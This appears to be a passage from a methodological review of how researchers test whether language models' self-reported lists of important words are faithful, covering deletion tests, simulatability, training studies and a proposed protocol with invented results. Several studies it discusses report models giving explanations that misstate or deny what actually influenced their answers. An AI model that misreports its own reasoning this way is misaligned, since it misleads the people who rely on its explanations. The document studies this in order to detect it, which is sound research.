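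Longer lists tend to raise these measures, although they tend to lower precision. Deleting six words usually changes the model's prediction more than deleting three, so a long zero-shot list may look more faithful than a short few-shot list even if it agrees less with the annotators. Comparisons of faithfulness, like those of agreement, should use lists of the same length.

To find out what examples did to a list, a researcher can test both lists under both prompts. These flip rates are invented:

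| Words deleted | Zero-shot prompt | Few-shot prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot list | 30% | 30% |
| Few-shot list | 30% | 45% |
| Random words | 15% | 15% |

Here the few-shot list has a higher flip rate than the zero-shot list only when the examples are in the prompt, which suggests that the examples changed which words the label depends on. If the few-shot list's flip rate were 45% under both prompts, the label would have depended on those words all along, and the examples would only have helped the model list them. If the few-shot list agreed better with the annotators but never had a higher flip rate than the zero-shot list, we could not infer anything from the better agreement about what drives the label.

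One of the two main objections to deletion tests is that deletion leaves unnatural text. Without "slow", "dull", "wastes" and "weak", the review reads "This and film a fine cast on jokes", and a model may change its answer because the sentence is broken. Comparing the result with random deletion helps because random deletion breaks sentences too, but losing "wastes" damages the grammar more than losing "fine". Drawing the random words from the same parts of speech makes the comparison fairer.

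The other objection is that the explanation and the prediction may come from different prompts. Many researchers ask for the label in one prompt and the salient words in another. If only the word prompt contains examples, rerunning the label prompt tests a few-shot word list against a zero-shot classifier. A poor result would not show that the list misdescribes the few-shot classifier.

### Word lists and flipped labels in 2024

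Madsen and colleagues designed a test for models that return only text. In one task, the model lists the words needed to determine the sentiment of a film review. The researchers replace those words with a redaction marker and ask for the sentiment again in a new session, so that the earlier conversation cannot influence the answer. The model may answer "unknown". The list passes if the model can no longer classify the review.

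They applied this to five models from the Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral families, on film reviews, two sets of reading questions and a task of judging whether one text implies another. The results depended on both model and task. The 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 gave faithful word lists on the implication task and on one set of reading questions, but not on film reviews. The 7-billion-parameter Mistral was much better than the other models on film reviews. Rewording the requests to Llama 2 made little difference.

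A marker for missing words may lead a model to answer "unknown". Madsen and colleagues reply that they got similar results when the model did the redacting, so the text was at least something the model would produce. But in both cases the model had to classify a text full of markers. Redacting random words would show how much the markers contribute.

They also kept only texts the model had classified correctly. In the same year, Fayyaz and colleagues objected to this practice because it can discard more than half of a dataset. They ran their own deletion test on every text. The table shows their flip rates for Mistral-7B before and after fine-tuning on labels, when they masked as many words as the annotators had marked.

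| Words masked | e-SNLI | FEVER | MedicalBios |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-reported | 1.0% → 16.3% | 1.7% → 7.3% | 19.3% → 8.9% |
| Input×Gradient | 0.0% → 41.3% | 14.3% → 11.7% | 28.4% → 16.8% |
| Random | 0.3% → 27.0% | 12.2% → 5.0% | 5.5% → 2.7% |
| Marked by annotators | 0.7% → 50.0% | 1.7% → 18.7% | 44.0% → 14.2% |
| All words | 0.0% → 68.7% | 1.7% → 23.0% | 100% → 85.0% |

Before fine-tuning, masking an entire e-SNLI pair never changed Mistral's label. No list of words could pass a deletion test, because the label hardly depended on the text. Fayyaz and colleagues attribute this to label bias. Llama-2, Llama-3 and GPT-3.5 answered "entailment" for more than 80% of the pairs.

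Leaving out misclassified texts hides this problem without solving it. Suppose a model answers "entailment" for all of 300 pairs, 100 of which are entailments. If we keep only the correct answers, the classifier appears perfect on the remaining 100 pairs, but the flip rate is still zero. We might then blame the explanations for a fault in the classifier. Keeping every text at least makes the low accuracy visible, and it includes the errors, where a faithful explanation would be most useful. But the average then mixes texts whose words mattered with texts whose words did not.

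The FEVER column shows that not every flip comes from lost evidence. Before fine-tuning, masking random words changed 12.2% of Mistral's labels, but masking the entire text changed only 1.7%. Partial masking must have changed the model's usual answer in some other way, perhaps by garbling the text.

After fine-tuning, Input×Gradient had a higher flip rate than self-report for all three open models on all three datasets. The margin was large on e-SNLI but only about three texts for Llama-3 on MedicalBios. On e-SNLI, the words that Mistral and Llama-3 self-reported did worse than random words. This may be partly because short or invalid lists masked less of the text.

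The annotators' words also flipped more labels than the fine-tuned models' own lists in all nine cases, so a list copied from the annotators would have been a better guide to what moved the label than the one the model gave. This is the best support for the argument that closer agreement makes a truer explanation. The annotators' words also flipped more labels than the models' lists on MedicalBios before fine-tuning, when the models were already accurate. On FEVER before fine-tuning, however, they flipped fewer labels than random words did for all three models. Cue agreement therefore seems to be some evidence of faithfulness only when a model has learned the task.

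Flip rates on MedicalBios mostly fell during fine-tuning, although accuracy rose. Fayyaz and colleagues suggest that the models learned to use more of the cues in each biography, so masking a few no longer changed the answer. A low flip rate can therefore occur even when the list of salient words is right, because the remaining words still support the same answer.

They also measured agreement on lists of words for the true label, but ran the deletion test on lists for the label the model had predicted. When the model was wrong, as it was for most e-SNLI pairs before fine-tuning, the list they had compared with the annotators' words was not the one they tested by deletion.

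### Changing features instead of deleting them

The main experiment in *Necessary or Sufficient?* avoids some of the problems with unnatural text. To test whether a client's age affected the choice of financial advisor, the researchers replaced it with a valid age range from the other end of the scale and left the rest of the profile unchanged. A feature's necessity score is the share of three trials in which the change altered the recommendation. For the sufficiency score, they marked the other 17 features as unknown and counted how often the model still chose the same advisor. Here, unlike in the sufficiency measure above, a high score means that the feature was enough. In the second task, rating the risk of a prompt, they removed whole risky passages.

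They compared these scores with the top three features named by eight models from the Claude, GPT and Gemini families, on 100 inputs per task.

| Average across models | Advisor | Prompt risk |
|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation with necessity | 0.349 | 0.431 |
| Rank correlation with sufficiency | 0.354 | 0.580 |
| A more necessary feature left out | 57.6% | 25.8% |
| A more sufficient feature left out | 58.1% | 8.9% |

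The last two rows count responses in which some uncited feature scored higher than the weakest of the three cited ones. A model that picked three of the 18 client fields at random would produce such a response more than 99% of the time if no scores were tied, so the lists do contain information. But the omissions are not trivial, since the most necessary uncited feature in the advisor task averaged 0.698, close to the first cited feature (0.731) and well above the third (0.482). This comparison favours the uncited feature somewhat, because the researchers picked the highest of many scores, each based on only three trials.

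In the risk task, the models cited attempts to bypass a chatbot's safeguards more often than any other feature, but openly harmful requests mattered most, with the highest necessity and sufficiency scores. A human reviewer might well have made the same choice as the models, since an attempted bypass sounds serious. A list of the models' cited reasons could therefore match annotators' choices and still point an operator to the wrong part of the prompt.

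More reasoning helped GPT-5.4 choose features but did not steadily improve how it ordered them. In the advisor task, the share of responses that left out a more sufficient feature fell from 76% with no reasoning to 40% at the highest setting. The correlation with necessity rose from 0.194 to 0.452 at the medium setting, then fell to 0.353 at the highest.

There may also be no single correct ranking for the model to report. In the advisor task, the necessity and sufficiency rankings of the cited features correlated at only 0.18 to 0.35, depending on the model. Changing a client's age might change the recommendation, even if the age alone is not enough to produce it. A prompt for the "most important" words does not specify whether to rank them by necessity or sufficiency.

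### Agreement with another model's cues

Patil (2025), in *Support-Contra Asymmetry in LLM Explanations*, a study revised since its release, compared DeepSeek-R1's written explanations with cues from simple linear classifiers instead of human marks. A linear classifier gives each word a weight, so it is easy to see which words in a text count for its chosen label and which count against it. Patil took the five strongest words of each kind and checked how many appeared in the explanation. These are the results with logistic regression:

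| | Supporting words mentioned | Contradicting words mentioned |
|---|---|---|
| Entity types, correct answers | 51.5% | 12.0% |
| Entity types, wrong answers | 30.2% | 21.1% |
| News topics, correct answers | 53.4% | 15.4% |
| News topics, wrong answers | 47.2% | 24.7% |
| Film reviews, correct answers | 27.7% | 13.0% |
| Film reviews, wrong answers | 21.2% | 19.8% |

Explanations of correct answers mentioned more supporting words and fewer contradicting ones on all three datasets. Patil takes this as a sign that explanations are not just made up afterwards. The pattern is weaker evidence than it looks, because "supporting" and "contradicting" refer to the linear classifier's label. When the classifier is right and DeepSeek-R1 is wrong, a contradicting word may favour DeepSeek-R1's answer. An explanation that merely argued for that answer would mention the word even if it had not influenced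 the model.

A removal test on the news articles supports this caution. DeepSeek-R1's accuracy was 84.8% without the supporting words and 85.4% without random words, so the words its explanations mentioned most often had little effect on accuracy. Removing them instead of random words changed 7.3% of the answers, but the changes largely cancelled out because 276 correct answers became wrong and 230 wrong ones became correct. Removing the contradicting words raised accuracy to 87.7%. Patil notes that the comparison measures overlap with outside evidence, not faithfulness.

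### Predicting what the model will do next

Researchers also judge an explanation by whether it helps someone predict the model's behaviour on new inputs, a property they call simulatability. Testing this doesn't require deleting words from the input, and researchers can use it to compare word lists with explanations written in full sentences.

*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (Hong and Roth, 2026) used 1,204 pairs of questions about Wikipedia passages. A second model, GPT-5-mini, was given a passage, the first question and the tested model's answer, and predicted the tested model's answer to the second question. It did this with and without an explanation of the first answer. The researchers wrote some explanations from measured salience, using sentences such as "The most important tokens for the model's prediction are…", and the tested model generated the others. The table shows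 how many percentage points each kind added to the share of exactly correct predictions.

| Explanation | Llama-3-8B | Mistral-7B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest-scoring word | −0.3 | −1.1 | 0.6 |
| Highest-scoring sentence | 16.9 | 9.9 | 14.7 |
| Model's explanation after answering | 3.2 | 2.8 | 4.5 |
| Model's step-by-step reasoning | 24.0 | 18.4 | 22.3 |

Salient words were almost useless for prediction, and listing three instead of one helped only slightly. They may still be faithful, since "1263" could be exactly the word that decided one answer without helping a reader predict the next. But their low predictive value limits what a user can learn from a word list, even one that closely matches the annotators' choices.

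The large gain from step-by-step reasoning also needs careful interpretation. When Hong and Roth gave GPT-5-mini Llama's reasoning to predict the other two models, the gain averaged 18.2 points, compared with 24.0 for Llama itself. About three quarters of the benefit therefore came from information about the passage that would help predict any model. In one example they print, the reasoning discusses the second question directly and nearly gives away the answer.

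Mayne and colleagues reached a more favourable conclusion about models' own explanations. Depending on the model, explanations corrected between 11% and 36.5% of the predictions that were wrong without them. Faithfulness by this measure rose steadily with size among six Qwen 3 models but showed no clear trend among commercial models. Neither study put human-marked examples in the prompt, so we do not know whether explanations that look more human also make a model easier to predict.

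### Training models to report what influenced them

Madsen and colleagues could not use examples because people don't know which words influence a model's output. In *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models*, Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka (2025) created examples by measuring the words' influence with occlusion, masking words instead of deleting them. For each text, they found the word that mattered most to the model's own label. They then trained the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of Tulu-2, an open chat model, to name that word when asked. They used 50,000 of these examples, plus 10,000 of the model's original training examples to keep it from forgetting other tasks.

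The table shows how often masking the named word changed the label.

| | Sentiment | SNLI | News topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, before training | 12.0% | 19.9% | 24.8% |
| 7B, trained on correct labels | 12.6% | 16.1% | 12.7% |
| 7B, trained on measured words | 30.0% | 45.7% | 19.9% |
| 13B, before training | 14.0% | 17.7% | 18.5% |
| 13B, trained on correct labels | 14.1% | 18.2% | 9.9% |
| 13B, trained on measured words | 25.5% | 29.9% | 28.1% |

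Training on measured words helped in five of the six cases. Training on correct labels hardly helped, which fits the finding by Fayyaz and colleagues that getting better at a task does not by itself improve a model's lists. A single word often cannot change the label, which limits how high these rates can go. Even the measured words used as targets changed only 34% of the 7-billion-parameter model's sentiment labels.

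The improvement carried over to longer lists. When the models could name any number of words for sentiment, the rate rose from 21.6% to 45.1% for the smaller model and from 23.4% to 43.5% for the larger one. Training the larger model on sentiment also raised its rate by 7.2 points on SNLI and 4.4 points on news topics, which it had not been trained to explain. It learned more than a fixed vocabulary, since its successful lists for sentiment often contained words such as "not" and "hate", while those for news contained "Iraq" and "Google".

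Doi and colleagues report no significant loss of accuracy, but training on measured words lowered accuracy on news topics from 75% to 53% for the smaller model and from 82% to 60% for the larger one. This drop complicates the results because a model that is less sure of its labels may change them more easily, whichever word is masked. Masking random words before and after training would show how much of the gain comes from better lists.

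In *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026) rewarded models for being open about what influenced their answers. They inserted a word into a question and checked whether the answer changed. In one example, Jordan stays late to finish a colleague's report, and the model has to say why. Adding "secretly" might change its answer from wanting to help to wanting to take credit. The model earns a reward if its explanation mentions "secretly" when the word changed the answer, or omits it when the word did not. A second version used hints such as "My teacher believes the answer is A".

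They scored Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B by the correlation between an insertion's influence on the answer and its mention in the explanation, which was near zero before training. Training raised it to 0.536 for Llama and 0.404 for Qwen on inserted words, and to 0.664 and 0.607 on hints. Half of the insertions in the test data had changed the answer, so if errors were evenly split, a correlation of 0.664 would mean the explanation was right about the hint's influence in 83% of cases. The models also did well on two datasets they had not trained on. Transfer between inserted words and hints was weak, with a correlation of 0.178 for Llama in one direction and no comparable effect in the other direction or for Qwen.

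Cheah and colleagues trained models just to answer yes or no when asked whether the insertion had changed their answer, and the models learned to do so. But when asked for an explanation, the models still tended to give generic reasons or deny the influence. A list of words can therefore leave out an influence that the model could identify if asked directly.

One weakness is that, before training, the researchers labelled which insertions mattered and did not update those labels as the model changed. They acknowledge that some of the gain may come from the model's answers drifting towards the old labels. Their test also covers one planted word or hint at a time, not everything that influenced the answer.

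Neither method used words that people had marked. The same idea could work in a prompt whose demonstrations mark the words found by masking instead of those chosen by annotators. If these demonstrations improved deletion results while human-marked ones improved only agreement, the comparison would distinguish more faithful explanations from ones that only imitate annotators. In a related experiment, Dhaini and colleagues filled prompts with the model's own explanations that had scored as most faithful. This raised accuracy slightly on average, but different faithfulness measures often favoured different explanations, and the study did not score new explanations.

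### Whether these tests suit language models

*From Plausible to Actionable* argues that existing faithfulness tests are unsuitable for models' explanations of themselves. Because answers vary between runs, a single changed label proves little. Trivial edits, such as removing a comma, can also change an answer. A model may also ignore the text and rely on what it learned in training, refuse to judge an incomplete text, or pick up on patterns that the edits introduced.

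Better experiments can deal with much of this. Running both the original and the edited text several times shows how often the label changes by chance. Deleting random words of the same kind shows how sensitive the model is to edits in general, so the results support a list only to the extent that deleting its words changes the label more often than deleting random ones. Replacing a value with another valid one, as in the advisor task, avoids gaps in the input. This is harder in prose, since changing "dull" to "lively" tests the effect of adding praise, not just of removing criticism.

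A model that ignores the text is less of a problem for these tests than the position paper suggests. If a model lists "dull" and "weak" as the words that decided its label but gives the same label without them, the list does not identify what the label depended on. The paper accepts that such a result can be evidence of an unfaithful explanation. But if other words in the text are enough for the same label, the list may be incomplete rather than false. The sufficiency test, which uses the listed words alone, helps to tell these cases apart.

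The paper proposes paying more attention to whether explanations help people make good decisions. It holds that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation, but it offers no new test of faithfulness. Anyone who adopts its proposal therefore still has to find out whether the listed words affected the output, and agreement with annotators cannot show this.

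## Using prompted models as explainers

A prompted model can list important words to mark evidence in a text for a human reader, to explain its own decision, or to explain another model's decision. Suppose a spam filter blocks a message because of its sender, and a language model lists "free" and "prize" as the important words. The list may help a reader see that the message is spam, but it does not explain why the filter blocked it.

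| Job | Do demonstrations help? | Test of success |
|---|---|---|
| Marking evidence for a reader | Sometimes, mainly when they show marked words | Agreement with people, compared with people's agreement with each other |
| Explaining the model's own decision | Unknown | Whether the model's output depends on the listed words |
| Explaining another model's decision | Yes in one study, when they show rankings from a good explanation method | Whether the other model's output depends on the listed words |

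### Marking evidence for a reader

Copying the annotators' habits is not a problem in this task, because the reader wants the words a careful person would have marked. Demonstrations can also direct a model to more specific evidence. In *Rethinking Synthetic Rationale Supervision for Disease Prediction*, demonstrations raised the share of Qwen3-8B's dementia assessments that mentioned cognitive tests from 70% to 99%. Averaged across models, the chance that predictions ranked a patient with the disease above one without it also rose, from 0.55 to 0.65.

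Kasner and colleagues found that models also mark errors at a fraction of the cost of crowd workers. *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* reports that both models and people agreed better with human annotators on major translation errors than on minor ones. A tool that highlights only major errors may therefore be more reliable than its average score suggests.

### Explaining the model's own decision

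A prompt can make a model's explanations match human annotations more closely while making them less faithful. Kalyvas and colleagues asked models to edit a text until their own label for it changed. When the prompt also asked the model to first name the evidence behind its original label, the edits were smaller and fell more often on words that annotators had marked, but they changed the label less often. The researchers attribute this to the structure that the prompt imposed. Their prompt added a step rather than worked examples, but demonstrations with marked cues could have the same effect.

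Models copy explanations from their prompts. *No Need for Explanations* (2025) compared models' written explanations with those in the worked examples, using a similarity score based on pairs of neighbouring words. The score was 0.152 when the prompt contained those explanations and 0.093 when it contained similar material without them.

Madsen and colleagues pointed out that people cannot supply true explanations for the demonstrations. A partial solution is to use only explanations that have passed a test. *On the Hardness of Faithful Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024) does this for step-by-step reasoning by choosing the most faithful examples for the prompt.

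In *Interpreting LLMs as Credit Risk Classifiers*, AlMarri, Marti and colleagues (2025) compared self-explanations with measured salience. They gave Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen-2.5-7B loan application details and asked for the probability that the borrower would repay. For 250 applications, they computed SHAP values from each model's own probabilities, unlike the kidney-injury study, which used those of another model. In a separate prompt, they asked each model whether each feature would affect an application positively, negatively or not at all. All the prompts were zero-shot.

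According to the abstract, the self-explanations often fail to match the SHAP values, but the paper's detailed comparison is more favourable to them. It covers two features, the lender's credit grade and the borrower's ratio of debt to income, for three models. Only one of the six combinations of model and feature shows a clear mismatch. In Gemma's self-explanation, a high debt ratio counts against the borrower, but its SHAP values show that high ratios raised the predicted chance of repayment.

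Even that mismatch is hard to interpret. The question about each feature did not mention a specific applicant, so Gemma may have stated a general fact about lending instead of explaining its own predictions. The SHAP values were also approximate, estimated from four random orderings of the features per application. The study shows that a sensible self-explanation can be wrong about the model, but it does not show how often this happens.

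In *Does Using Counterfactual Help LLMs Explain Textual Importance in Classification?*, Tan, Cheung and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o and Llama 3 70B classify 100 reviews from each of three collections and list a fixed number of the most important words. They then masked those words, asked the same model to fill the gaps so that the sentiment flipped, and had it classify the result. On short film reviews, the label flipped for 62% of GPT-4o's one-word lists. The share rose to 69% when GPT-4o saw an edited review with the opposite label before choosing the word.

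The paper reports no results for replacing randomly chosen words. This comparison matters because filling a gap adds new text, which could itself change the label. The label flipped for at least 93% of the three-word lists, but Amazon reviews averaged only 11 words, so a model could probably reverse the sentiment by filling any three gaps. Deleting the words without replacing them is a stricter test.

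### Explaining another model's decision

A model may be better at explaining itself than other models are. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) found that models trained to explain their own internal workings did so more accurately than other models, even more capable ones. Mayne and colleagues found a small advantage without such training. They compared each model's explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer, measuring how much each explanation helped to predict the original model's other answers.

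For the GPT-5 family, the models' own explanations removed 35.9% of the prediction errors, and the replacement explanations removed 31.7%. Across all five families, the replacements kept about 88% to 95% of the benefit. A model given only the question and the answer could therefore provide most of what made the explanations useful.

In *In-Context Explainers*, Kroeger, Ley and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-4 more information about the model it had to explain. In one approach, the prompt contained 16 slightly altered inputs with the classifier's outputs, and GPT-4 had to name the most important features. In another, it contained ordinary inputs and outputs with feature rankings from a standard method such as LIME or SHAP. These ranked examples are cue-marked demonstrations in which a program did the marking.

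The table shows results for a logistic regression trained on criminal records. The model gives each feature a fixed weight, so its ranking of the features is known. Each score is roughly the share of features that an explanation put in the right position.

| Method | Its own rankings | GPT-4 after seeing its rankings |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | 1.000 | 0.958 |
| Gradients | 1.000 | 0.990 |
| SHAP | 0.200 | 0.216 |
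| Input×Gradient | 0.195 | 0.247 |

GPT-4 was almost perfect or very poor at explaining the same classifier, depending on which method's rankings were in the prompt. Copying may explain nearly all of its best scores. In a logistic regression, gradients rank the features in the same order for every input, so GPT-4 only had to repeat the order in the examples. SHAP and Input×Gradient measure how much a feature contributed to one prediction, which can be little even if its weight is large, so the low scores for these methods don't make them bad.

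When GPT-4 had to work from altered inputs, it did better than chance overall but sometimes did worse. With the simpler instructions, it correctly named the top feature of the criminal-records classifier about 1% of the time, compared with 13% for random choice. Kroeger and colleagues attribute this to GPT-4 listing features of similar importance in alphabetical order.

They also gave GPT-4 sixteen shortened versions of each review and asked it to explain a small sentiment classifier. The table shows the average change in the classifier's probability when they removed the top one to three words.

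| Source of the words | Yelp | IMDb | Amazon |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, simple instructions | 0.300 | 0.332 | 0.409 |
| GPT-4, detailed instructions | 0.349 | 0.318 | 0.386 |
| LIME with 16 altered texts | 0.380 | 0.359 | 0.396 |
| LIME, full version | 0.382 | 0.486 | 0.429 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.291 | 0.217 | 0.263 |
| Random words | 0.271 | 0.291 | 0.304 |

The paper emphasises that GPT-4 beat the gradient methods, but integrated gradients did worse than random words on two of the three datasets. GPT-4's lead over random words is reasonably clear only on Amazon, because each figure has a standard error of about 0.04.

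GPT-4o did much worse on longer texts. In *Understanding Transformer-Based Classifications of Medical Text Using a Large Language Model*, Zhou, Saha and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o explain a BioLinkBERT classifier that judges whether medical studies use rigorous methods. They chose 200 studies, favoring those where the classifier was unsure. GPT-4o could mask any tokens and see the classifier's new output. It masked each token separately, tried 10 rounds of combinations, and then gave every token a score.

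To test the importance scores, the researchers masked tokens in order of importance and averaged the change in the classifier's probability, counting changes in the predicted direction as positive. The average was 0.222 for SHAP and 0.225 for integrated gradients. For GPT-4o, it was 0.029 when given the tokens and 0.025 when given only their position numbers. GPT-4o's importance scores barely correlated with those of SHAP or integrated gradients.

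GPT-4o was given the effect of masking each token, which was enough information for a reasonable explanation. Reporting those effects would have produced ordinary occlusion scores. But masking the tokens that GPT-4o scored as evidence against rigour lowered the probability of "rigorous", when it should have raised it. Reversing the signs of all its scores did not help. The method was also the slowest of those tested and cost about one dollar per study.

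The two experiments differ in more than the version of GPT-4. Kroeger and colleagues asked for a few top features or words, whereas Zhou and colleagues asked for a number for each of about 400 tokens per text. Zhou and colleagues also used only zero-shot prompts and left few-shot prompts to future work. Demonstrations with SHAP rankings might help, but anyone who has SHAP values and access to the classifier can use SHAP directly.

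### A test with deliberately wrong cues

The experiment with LIME and SHAP rankings suggests a way to test whether a model explains its own decisions by imitating the examples in its prompt. A model that does this should list the kind of word the examples mark even when the marks are wrong. Dhaini and colleagues tried something similar with written explanations. Accuracy on e-SNLI was 0.113 lower when the explanations in the examples came from a different dataset than when they were selected for faithfulness. The effect on salience is unknown.

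The following protocol would measure it for film reviews averaging 20 words, of which annotators have marked four.

1. **Prepare four kinds of prompt.** One has no demonstrations. The others share the same six reviews and labels, but one shows only the labels, one also shows the annotators' words, and one shows wrong words.
2. **Choose wrong words by a rule.** Random marks would give the model no pattern to follow. The wrong words could be nouns such as "film" and "cast", excluding any that annotators marked. Both marked versions should have the same number of marks, and the test reviews need enough nouns for the model to follow the rule.
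3. **Ask for the label before the words.** The model first returns a label. A second message then asks for exactly four words from the review, in order of importance. The demonstrations use the same order, with the label before any marks.
4. **Measure salience under the same prompt.** Remove one word of the test review at a time, leave everything else in the prompt unchanged, and record the change in the log-odds of the original label. The four words with the largest drops form the measured list.
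5. **Delete each self-reported list as a whole.** Compare how often the label changes with the result of deleting four random words. This also catches redundant words, which single removals miss.
6. **Repeat with different examples.** Use five sets of six reviews, each in four orders, and ask for every list five times. Compare averages between sets.
7. **Report chance levels and failures.** Include the scores of random four-word lists, the model's accuracy, and the number of lists with the wrong length or with words that are not in the review.

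With 200 test reviews, this design requires 61 prompts, about 256,000 short runs for removing single words, and 61,000 self-reported lists. A smaller study could use fewer reviews but should keep several sets of examples. Testing a second wrong rule, such as marking the first four words of each review, would show whether the result is specific to nouns.

The prompt with wrong marks can produce four patterns:

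| Self-reported words | Measured words | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Shift to nouns | Stay the same | The list is imitation |
| Shift to nouns | Shift to nouns | The examples changed what the label depends on, and the list may be accurate |
| Stay the same | Shift to nouns | The list leaves out a real influence |
| Stay the same | Stay the same | The model ignored the wrong marks |

If the model ignores the wrong marks, it may still copy correct marks, because these resemble the words it would list anyway. If both lists shift to nouns, the wrong marks may have damaged the classifier, so its accuracy needs checking.

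### An invented set of results

All the numbers in this table are invented. The columns for annotated words and nouns show their share of each four-word list. The last column shows how often the label changed when the researcher deleted the self-reported words.

| Demonstrations | Self-report: annotated words | Self-report: nouns | Measured: annotated words | Measured: nouns | Labels changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
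| None | 55% | 20% | 60% | 12% | 34% |
| Labels only | 57% | 19% | 62% | 11% | 35% |
| Correct marks | 78% | 8% | 63% | 11% | 40% |
| Wrong marks | 22% | 65% | 59% | 13% | 14% |
| Random words | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 12% |

Suppose also that accuracy is about 95% with every prompt, and that averages typically differ by 4 points between sets of examples. When the marks are wrong, nouns rise from 20% to 65% of the self-reported words but stay at about 12% of the measured ones. Deleting the self-reported words changes the label hardly more often than deleting random words. The model has copied the kind of word it was shown, but its labels still depend on the same words.

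In the row for correct marks, agreement with the annotators rises from 55% to 78%, but the measured words barely change, so the examples mainly taught the model what to list. The rise would look like a clear success in a study that measured only agreement. The lists still became somewhat better explanations on average, because the labels already depended largely on the words that annotators mark. Deleting the listed words now changes the label in 40% of reviews, up from 34%.

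The average can hide reviews for which the examples make the self-reported lists worse. Suppose that in 40 of the 200 reviews, annotators marked none of the measured words. The model may be relying on an actor's name, for example. For these reviews, the self-reported words match 35% of the measured words without examples but only 20% with correctly marked examples, which is the chance level. A study should report these reviews separately, because they are the ones where a user most needs to know that something is wrong.

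If label-only demonstrations had raised the share of annotated words in both lists, we would conclude that the examples changed how the model classifies the reviews. A rise only in the self-reported list would need another explanation, such as the examples clarifying the request.

### What to tell the user

Readers should be able to see the prompt that produced a list of important words, including whether the model gave the label before or after the words. Because "few-shot" alone is too vague, they should also know how many examples the prompt contained, whether the examples had marked words, and who or what marked them.

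The user also needs to know whether anyone tested the lists against the model's behaviour, and how. "Tested for faithfulness" is too vague, because when Dhaini and colleagues scored the same explanations with two faithfulness measures, the measures gave opposite results for about half of them. With the invented results above, a suitable note would be: "The model labelled this review and then listed four words. Its prompt contained six examples with words marked by people. In tests on 200 other reviews, deleting the listed words changed the label 40% of the time, compared with 12% for random words." If nobody has run such a test, the note should describe the words as possible evidence for the label, not as the model's reasons.
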